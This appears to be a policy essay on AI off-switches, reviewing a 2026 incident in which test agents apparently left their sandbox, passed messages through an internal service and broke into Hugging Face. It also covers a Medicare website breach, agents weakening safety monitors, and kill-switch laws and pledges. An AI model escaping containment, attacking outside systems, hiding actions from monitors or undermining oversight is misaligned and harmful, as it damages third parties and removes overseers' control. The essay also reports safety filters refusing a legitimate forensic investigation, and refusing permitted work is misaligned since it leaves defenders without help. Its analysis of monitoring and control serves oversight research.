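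The June alert came on a Saturday, OpenAI opened its July incident on a Sunday, and the intrusion into Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday. Nobody has shown that thin weekend staffing affected OpenAI's decisions, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Three warnings before the breach

The team that saw odd behaviour in May had the earliest warning, but its observation did not reach the leaders who dealt with the incident in July. OpenAI has not said publicly which team it was or whom it told.

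The June warning is harder to excuse. On-call staff traced the alert to a particular test and worked out that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages and to move through the network. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this decision in its account. One plausible explanation is that suspicious network activity seems less alarming when it comes from a hacking test, since the agents are supposed to be attacking something.

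In July the company responded, but treated the problem as a fault in one service. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the supplier. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day. The repairs had closed one way out, but the agents kept looking for others. The leaders in charge did not yet know about the message board or why it mattered, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days before the incident opened.

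### Where the accounts disagree

In late July Reuters reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack until after Hugging Face had ended it and the FBI had been told. Antena 3's *Reuters*, a Romanian summary of that story, adds that an OpenAI spokeswoman complained of "inaccuracies" but would not identify them. A month later OpenAI's own report confirmed the main point. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

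The accounts also use different starting dates. Reuters' sources said the agent first tried to leave its test environment on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the renewed internet access to 8 July and the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face reconstructed actions from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, but it counts only about two and a half days inside its own systems. These dates are mostly compatible, because the agents spent the first two days preparing on other companies' services.

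A smaller disagreement concerns when the two companies first spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, puts the first contact on 16 July, while OpenAI's written report puts it on 17 July. In both accounts, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed its data. Reuters' sources said about 20 July, but they probably meant the later conversation in which the companies discovered the link. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials from the same set after the attack.

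The most important disagreement is over who caught the agents. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's side. But OpenAI did not mention that Hugging Face had done so six days before OpenAI's alert, or that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. Those facts came out five weeks later.

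### Which of the five conditions failed

OpenAI could stop its own tests and did so once staff decided to. The method was probably clumsy. The company has since started building tools that find and halt tests by the type of work, agent or task, which suggests that responders in July had to find them one by one. The AI Kill Switch Act would have made little difference here if it only required OpenAI to have a switch.

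The second condition, that someone notices a stop is needed, was repeatedly not met. OpenAI staff noticed something on at least three occasions before the breach, but each group saw only part of what was happening or misjudged it.

It is less clear whether authority to stop the tests was a problem. OpenAI has promised firmer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, so the old rules were probably vague. There is no published evidence that anyone saw the danger and let the tests run to avoid what OpenAI would lose by stopping them. OpenAI restarted the tests after two days, perhaps under pressure to get on with the research, but staff had by then made repairs they thought were adequate.

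Hugging Face, the victim, made the first effective stop by shutting the agents out of its own systems. That was the only off-switch it had, and the agents kept attacking OpenAI's network for another six days. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it did not know which model was behind the agents, so it had no company to call. An outsider in that position can do little more than protect itself and warn others.

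Safety filters also hindered the response. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the leading hosted models refused because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Defenders had complained about the new filter on Fable 5 for much the same reason.

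### A rule that makes stopping the default

OpenAI already had monitoring software that could have helped. It scans a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of cheating or evading controls. OpenAI ran it on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, which it considered the riskiest uses, but not on these tests. Citigroup had left a similar gap between its New York and London desks.

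The monitors now cover all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

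The important change is that the staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it and found none that persuaded them. If somebody had classed the June alert as severe, the new rule would have called for a pause two weeks before the breach, because the staff had confirmed that the strange activity was real.

The rule still relies on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases.

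### How much sooner would the alarm have come?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the break-in, so staff would have been alerted at least nine days earlier. If they had then followed the 30-minute rule, the break-in would probably not have happened.

The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI ran the comparison itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. A monitor usually does better on a known case than on a new one. An early alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. The June alert came 14 days before the breach, much earlier than the alarm in OpenAI's estimate, but didn't prevent it.

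A real test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have been stopped. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is five times the limit in the new rule, though much less than eight days. Having an automatic stop may have made things worse for a while, because people who expect a run to stop when something goes wrong can assume all is well if it keeps going.

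Agents can also interfere with the monitors. In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so. The same month METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

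### The price of false alarms

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. That is a considerable amount for a company short of chips, and monitoring requires it even when no agent is paused.

False alarms can also make staff reluctant to pause a test. Suppose that pausing for an hour wastes $20,000 of computing time, and that missing a real escape costs $10 million in repairs, investigations and lost trust. Pausing for every alarm is then worthwhile if at least one in 500 is real, so OpenAI should tolerate many false alarms during testing.

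The calculation omits the effect of 499 false alarms on the people who answer them. After so many, they may clear a real alert as carelessly as the Citigroup trader did. OpenAI's rule uses the word "conclusively" to prevent this, but the person deciding what counts as conclusive may be a tired engineer at 4 a.m. Automatic stops in trading avoid the problem because they only compare two numbers. OpenAI's monitors have to classify a long chain of reasoning and actions as innocent or not, and they will sometimes get it wrong.

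OpenAI had already met this problem with a model built for long tasks, which it let some of its staff use. The model's monitor could pause a session and ask the user to review what had happened, and the user could continue if the alarm was false. IT Brief UK reports that the first controls were deliberately cautious and that OpenAI later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such adjustments are reasonable as long as somebody reviews them later, which Citigroup had failed to do.

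The same rule would be much more disruptive for an AI system running a company. Pausing a test delays some research, but pausing a system that pays suppliers and schedules deliveries, even for an hour at the wrong time, could spoil food or leave a hospital without supplies. The system's owner would want far fewer than 499 false alarms for each real one. The owner could limit the disruption by pausing only part of the system, such as its internet access, while staff investigate.

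### Two pauses in development

After the incident, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did this partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in the company's safety policy.

The pause was only partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune (2026) reports, and some research resumed as soon as staff had moved it to more secure systems. But the largest planned training run was still on hold when OpenAI published its report on 26 August, long after the two weeks had ended.

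In Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a lab gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. Axios warned that market pressure would influence how long such efforts last.

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI began a second, broader pause, which covered all training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. OpenAI announced the broader pause on 26 September and restarted training on 1 October, so the pause was public for five days. Asianet Newsable's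 *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives its length as 11 days, which seems to count from the day of the incident.

On 28 September, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The delay held back a product the company could have been selling.

These pauses are the best evidence so far that an AI company will accept some losses to stop. OpenAI chose them without a government order, whereas Anthropic had kept Fable 5 online in June until it received one. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing public failure, when state attorneys general were asking it to preserve documents and continuing would have hurt it too. It is less clear what the company would do about a danger that only its staff knew of.

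### The Medicare breach: 84 days before the email

In a separate incident on 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent doing an internal test on medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached some non-public files, but the Australian government said the agent saw no personal information.

OpenAI found the breach in August while reviewing billions of past runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the email went to a public inbox that often received hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day.

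Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to trace the delay. By Australian dates, 88 days passed between the breach and the agency taking the website offline on 15 September. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to record the incident, OpenAI took another 29 to email the agency, and the agency took five more to read the email and confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

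OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was sensible, since a mistaken report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI took only a day to go public after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. In Australia, nobody else knew about the breach. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an inquiry, which will also examine why the country's security agencies missed it.

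By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation that had not spotted the activity itself got its first chance to fix the weakness when OpenAI told it, weeks or months after the agent had used that weakness.

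## Pledges and laws that require a way to stop, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious work and can change it at any time. In 2023, Anthropic made a broader promise to stop, which it withdrew in February 2026. Lawmakers in California, Brussels and Washington have been trying to write duties that a company can't withdraw.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, and each level required stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model weights. Staff would test a model repeatedly during training. If it was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training it or hold back its release until they were.

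The promise was weaker for models that customers already used. If one turned out to be more dangerous than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and look for the fewest extra safeguards that would let existing customers keep it. The company expected to withdraw a model altogether only rarely.

A company that must pause if its safeguards are late has a good reason to finish them early, and the policy seems to have worked this way at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the next level's safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards in place.

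The February 2026 version dropped the promise to pause alone. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company also promised regular public reports on risk. Its main reason for the change was that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on. It added that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could hardly achieve the old policy's strongest safeguards without help from the rest of the industry.

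Critics answer that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and that a promise to stop is of little use if it lapses whenever those rivals keep going. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly without ever setting off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because it had dropped the promise.

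Anthropic's argument follows the same logic as the furniture maker's calculation, in which stopping was too expensive unless a rival stopped too. But OpenAI twice paused important training in 2026 without waiting for anyone, so a lab can halt on its own, at least briefly. The 2023 promise was valuable because Anthropic made it before knowing how much money would be at stake. The condition that replaced it is easy to escape, since any company in a close race can say it isn't leading.

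Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly backed him, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then suggested mandatory kill switches. Clark's suggestion is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise, since a legal duty would bind its rivals too, though it is much easier for a company to ask for a law than to obey one.

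### Promises made together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, jointly promised that each would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks were intolerable. A company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The pledge does not require anyone to be able to halt a system that is already running, although some newspapers called it a kill switch.

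The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, so its wording is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 policy. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise.

American companies signed another set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Earlier that month, according to Axios, Trump had said that people "always have something to stop them". In December, the White House announced deadlines for six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and for minimum standards on internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these is a promise to stop anything, but the standards could still include an off-switch, since it would fit naturally among internal controls.

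### California's "full shutdown" duty

California came close to making an off-switch compulsory in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to keep the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would order a shutdown, taking account of any disruption to critical infrastructure.

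The bill also required cloud companies to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running, if that customer rented enough computing power to train one of these models. This would have helped with an automated company that ran a downloaded model on rented computers, because the model's maker can't shut down a downloaded copy.

*California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the companies that spoke against the bill, partly over "technically infeasible requirements". In Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that the makers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill well intentioned but ill informed.

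The shutdown duty worried people who share model weights freely. Early drafts seemed to make developers responsible for copies on other people's computers, which they could not stop. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control, which made it feasible but left every other copy without a switch. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, still argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might later shut down.

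Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that this would cover a large model answering harmless questions but exempt a small one making decisions about a power grid, and that the public might feel safer than it was.

### What the later state laws kept

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts. Jackson notes that it did not mention a kill switch. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, did not require one. According to a California State Assembly summary, the law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for handling serious risks. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that they must report critical safety incidents, and that Illinois and New York have similar laws.

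SB 53 makes the promises in a company's published plan enforceable for as long as they stay in the plan. If the plan includes an off-switch, California can fine the company for not having one. But the company can remove the promise if it publishes the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Newsom returned to the idea he had vetoed. In September he asked officials and outside experts how the state could require a kill switch. In November they recommended that companies have to develop independently checked procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

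Newsom's report describes several layers of intervention instead of one button, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The Jordanian news site Khaberni's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* lists some of them: ending training, disabling agents and restricting access, with the help of cloud companies. Independent bodies would regularly test these measures and check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. With these tests, a switch that worked for the first generation of a system would be less likely to disappear unnoticed by the tenth, as it might in the Production Web.

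The quality of those tests would depend on the testers. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a METR staff member told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so they can keep working with them. The experts therefore suggested that officials might choose which auditor examines which company.

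According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would act only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the mildest effective measure and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

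None of this is law. Newsom wanted the legislature to act before he leaves office in January, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he said on 1 December that the decision on a special session would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. The new legislature meets on 7 December.

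### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, includes a stop-button requirement that does not apply yet. Under Article 14, makers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that human overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar, and so that the systems halt in a safe state. A system running cranes, for example, would have to lower its load before stopping.

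The Act also covers the people who will use the button. A business that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. If the business has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and tell the maker and the authorities. European law therefore requires a switch and also requires the business to use it in such cases, even when stopping is expensive.

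The duty was set to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as machinery and lifts. Industry had complained that the technical standards it needed in order to comply were late.

Whether Article 14 would apply to a company run by AI depends on what the company does. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, dismissing and managing workers, deciding who gets credit, and safety functions in the supply of water, gas and electricity. If Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco shop, hired its staff in Paris, that part of its work would be covered. Choosing stock, buying materials and building factories are not on the list. A company that replaced its last worker with a robot would have no staff to manage, so one of the main reasons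 for requiring a stop button would cease to apply at the same time as people lost their other ways of stopping the company.

The Act has a different rule for the large models that many such systems run on. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. This power resembles the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it comes with a legal procedure designed for AI.

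### What the AI Kill Switch Act says

The bill that has drawn the most attention in the United States is H.R. 9917, the House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product that contains one, and offer it to others, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security must update these definitions within 90 days after the bill becomes law and every year after that, so the coverage could change a great deal.

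The Secretary would have to make covered companies maintain four abilities:

1. Stop the model from producing any output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring gentler measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk, such as slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure matters most for automated companies, because it could let a warehouse keep delivering food while the newer model was off. But the bill does not itself require this measure, and a backup works only if somebody has kept it ready.

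### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
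- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission.

Incidents during structured testing do not count. Under the bill's text, a credible risk is enough for the gentler measures that companies would maintain, but an emergency order requires an incident, although Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that backs the bill, described it as allowing the government to act on a "credible risk" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

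The same announcement presents the bill as an answer to the June suspension, when officials "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the government's complaint about Fable 5 was a weakness in the model's safeguards, which isn't clearly one of the four kinds of incident.

A company that receives an order must obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and activity records, and warn users where it can. The department then checks that the company has complied. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

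The bill lacks two useful provisions. It does not specify when an order ends or what a company must do to have it lifted, whereas California's plan would end an order once the danger had passed. The bill also requires companies to maintain the four abilities but not to test them. The department could add both provisions when it writes the detailed rules.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If there isn't one, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill, but by then Lieu will be part of the leadership that sets the agenda for the House's new Democratic majority.

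### Would it stop an automated company?

If an AI system runs the furniture maker and one of the four kinds of incident happens, the government's options depend largely on where the company gets its model.

| The furniture maker's model | Who is covered | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model from a large AI company | The AI company | Suspend the furniture maker's account, or stop the model for everyone |
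| A downloaded copy on the furniture maker's own computers | Nobody who controls that copy | Nothing |
| A $100 million model that it developed and uses only itself | Nobody | Nothing |
| The same model, if it also sells access and earned $500 million from it last year | The furniture maker | Any of the four actions |

In the first case, suspending one account is proportionate because it would not affect the AI company's other customers. But the AI company would have to know which account was causing the trouble. If the furniture maker also had an account with a second supplier, the government would need to find that one too.

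A firm that only uses a model internally seems to fall outside the bill, because it does not offer the technology to anyone else. Critch's companies mostly fit this description, since they sell goods and materials but do not share the software that runs them. The bill would also leave out any cloud company that rented them computers, which SB 1047 would have covered. The Secretary could try to close these gaps by changing the definitions, though companies would probably argue in court that Congress had not meant to cover every large user of AI.

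Now suppose the system works as its owner intended and slowly drains a river. It was given the goal of increasing output, and it has not disobeyed a shutdown order or hidden anything. If each of forty factories along the river causes $5 million of damage a year, the total is $200 million, but no single factory comes near the $100 million threshold. If all forty used the same model, the government might try to combine the damage. It would then have to show that the damage was unintended, and the phrase "a developer or operator" leaves room to argue about whose intention counts.

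The bill targets sudden failures, so gradual depletion may never trigger it. An ordinary water permit with a limit on pumping would protect the river better. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear may also never trigger the bill, since no single day's decisions would amount to an incident.

### Would the July attack have counted?

Lieu's office cites the attack on Hugging Face as one of the main reasons for the bill, but Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would have covered it. The agents were taking part in a test, and the bill does not count incidents in structured testing. They were also using a model that OpenAI had not released.

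The government would have a good answer to the first point. The bill defines red-teaming, the deliberate search for a system's weaknesses, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Breaking into another company's computers was not part of the test. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define, and that the episode began in such a test.

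The text is less clear on the second point than it looks. It applies to companies that offer large models to others, but a covered company's duties extend to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a model still in the laboratory. Congress could settle both questions by adding that an incident counts as soon as it affects anybody outside the company.

Even on a favourable reading, the reporting deadline would have come too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On-call staff at OpenAI identified the agents' strange behaviour on 27 June. Counting from that date, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Counting from 5 July, when OpenAI opened its own security incident, it would have been due on 20 July, the day after the company began halting the tests. Under California's proposed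 48-hour limit, counted from 27 June, the report would have been due by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in. Either deadline would have helped only if the staff had recognised a serious incident, and in June they did not.

### Is $20 million a day enough?

A company that broke the bill's general rules, for instance by having no off-switch, could face a fine of up to $2 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would first have to give notice and offer a hearing.

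These are large sums for the smallest companies the bill covers. A company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the top fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the top fine would be about 11% of its daily revenue.

If the government ordered Anthropic to stop a model that brought in half its revenue, the company would lose nearly $650 million in sales by obeying for a week, but would pay at most $140 million in fines for refusing. Obeying would reduce profit by less than the lost sales, because the company would save some running costs and many customers would switch to its other models. Still, a fine that doesn't grow with the company gives the biggest developers the weakest reason to obey. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by setting penalties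 as a share of worldwide revenue.

Besides the fines, the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to take the company to court. A judge could order it to comply, and executives who defied the judge would risk jail for contempt. Anthropic disagreed with the June letter, which also threatened criminal penalties, but obeyed it. Large American companies seldom defy a direct order of this kind, so the fines probably matter most for a company that is slow to build a switch or argues about what an order means.

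Courts can also act without a kill-switch law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, four months after it happened. A lawsuit can make other companies more careful and can occasionally lead to an urgent court order, but it is a slow way to stop a running system.

### Who should decide?

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it without a full debate, which any one senator can prevent by objecting. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions,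 and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

Paul's example is weaker against the House bill, because the bill's cost and revenue thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. A prescription service could still stop working if it relied on a large model that the government had ordered offline.

Kennedy's version keeps politicians from controlling the switch, but it does little about a company that has a switch and doesn't want to use it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build. The House bill and California's plan give the decision to an official, who wouldn't lose sales by shutting a system down. But that official would know less about the system than the company does, and would come under pressure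 from the company's customers. A sensible law needs to involve both the company and the official, with the company expected to act first and the official able to act if it doesn't. California's plan comes closest to this.

### A false sense of safety

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that companies would meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls the likely result "a sort of false baseline of safety". Knight Capital is a good example, since its compliance staff had concluded before the accident that the firm met the SEC's rule.

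Supporters reply that a minimum is better than nothing. In comments to Newsweek, the lawyer Parag Amin compared a kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison is fair, but inspectors also check extinguishers, so Thierer's objection is a better argument for testing the switch than for having no law.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument for the bill. He compares off-switches to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies will build switches without a law. A legal duty is more useful where customers wouldn't notice a missing switch, or where the harm falls on people other than the customer.

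### A switch that attackers could seize

*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by a group of lawyers and technologists, objects that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It begins with an imaginary AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that relied on those passwords would also fail. A working switch could be dangerous too, because anyone who stole control of it could cut off every hospital, bank and airline using the model.

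Under the House bill, the government would send an order and the company would carry it out with its own controls. This limits this danger because there would be no central switch to attack. Large AI companies already have controls that can cut off all their customers, and attackers could try to steal these whether or not the bill passes. But a law might lead companies to build faster controls that need fewer people's approval to use, and those would be easier to misuse. Requiring two people to confirm a full shutdown would reduce the risk but add a short delay.

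The objection is much stronger against switches built into chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a related proposal for chips that run only with a valid licence. Such a system could stop a downloaded model that no company controls. But an attacker who blocked the messages could shut down every chip that needed them, including those running an electricity grid. Axios reports that the think tank wants the technology hardened against tampering first.

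### Political misuse

A government that can switch off an AI model might do so to punish a company or silence a source of information. Thierer thinks any mandatory switch over a communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if abused. He also raises the constitutional protection of free speech. According to Reason, similar fears helped defeat an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010.

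The bill has some protections. The Secretary must identify an incident, consult two other officials, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress, and a court can review the decision. But the Secretary also updates the definitions of who is covered, decides whether an incident has occurred and hears the first appeal. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it would turn off and when. The bill does specify who may use it, but its broadest trigger, a system pursuing an unintended goal, could apply in many situations, because even a chatbot that gives a rude answer is arguably doing something nobody intended.

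Supporters can point out that officials used an export rule for the June shutdown when they had no such law. A specific law could restrain officials more than the present confusion does, especially if orders expired after a week or two unless a judge renewed them. The bill has no such limit, and adding one would answer much of this objection without slowing the first response.

### Models outside any company's control

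No American law can easily stop a model running on a private computer in another country. Thierer argues that a law requiring kill switches would put American developers at a disadvantage because it would not bind Chinese ones. Such a law could also push customers who fear a sudden shutdown towards downloaded models, which nobody else can stop.

That danger is real, but a duty to have a switch changes little for a hosted service, which can already cut off its customers. Customers are more likely to leave because the government uses the switch often or with little warning than because the switch exists.

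California's report concedes that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, according to Khaberni. Vermeer told Hall that disabling them worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing", whereas cutting off one site can be as simple as unplugging a cable. Vermeer thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. These measures work only if somebody knows where the system is running, and neither the House bill nor the Senate bill would require an automated company to tell anyone where that is.
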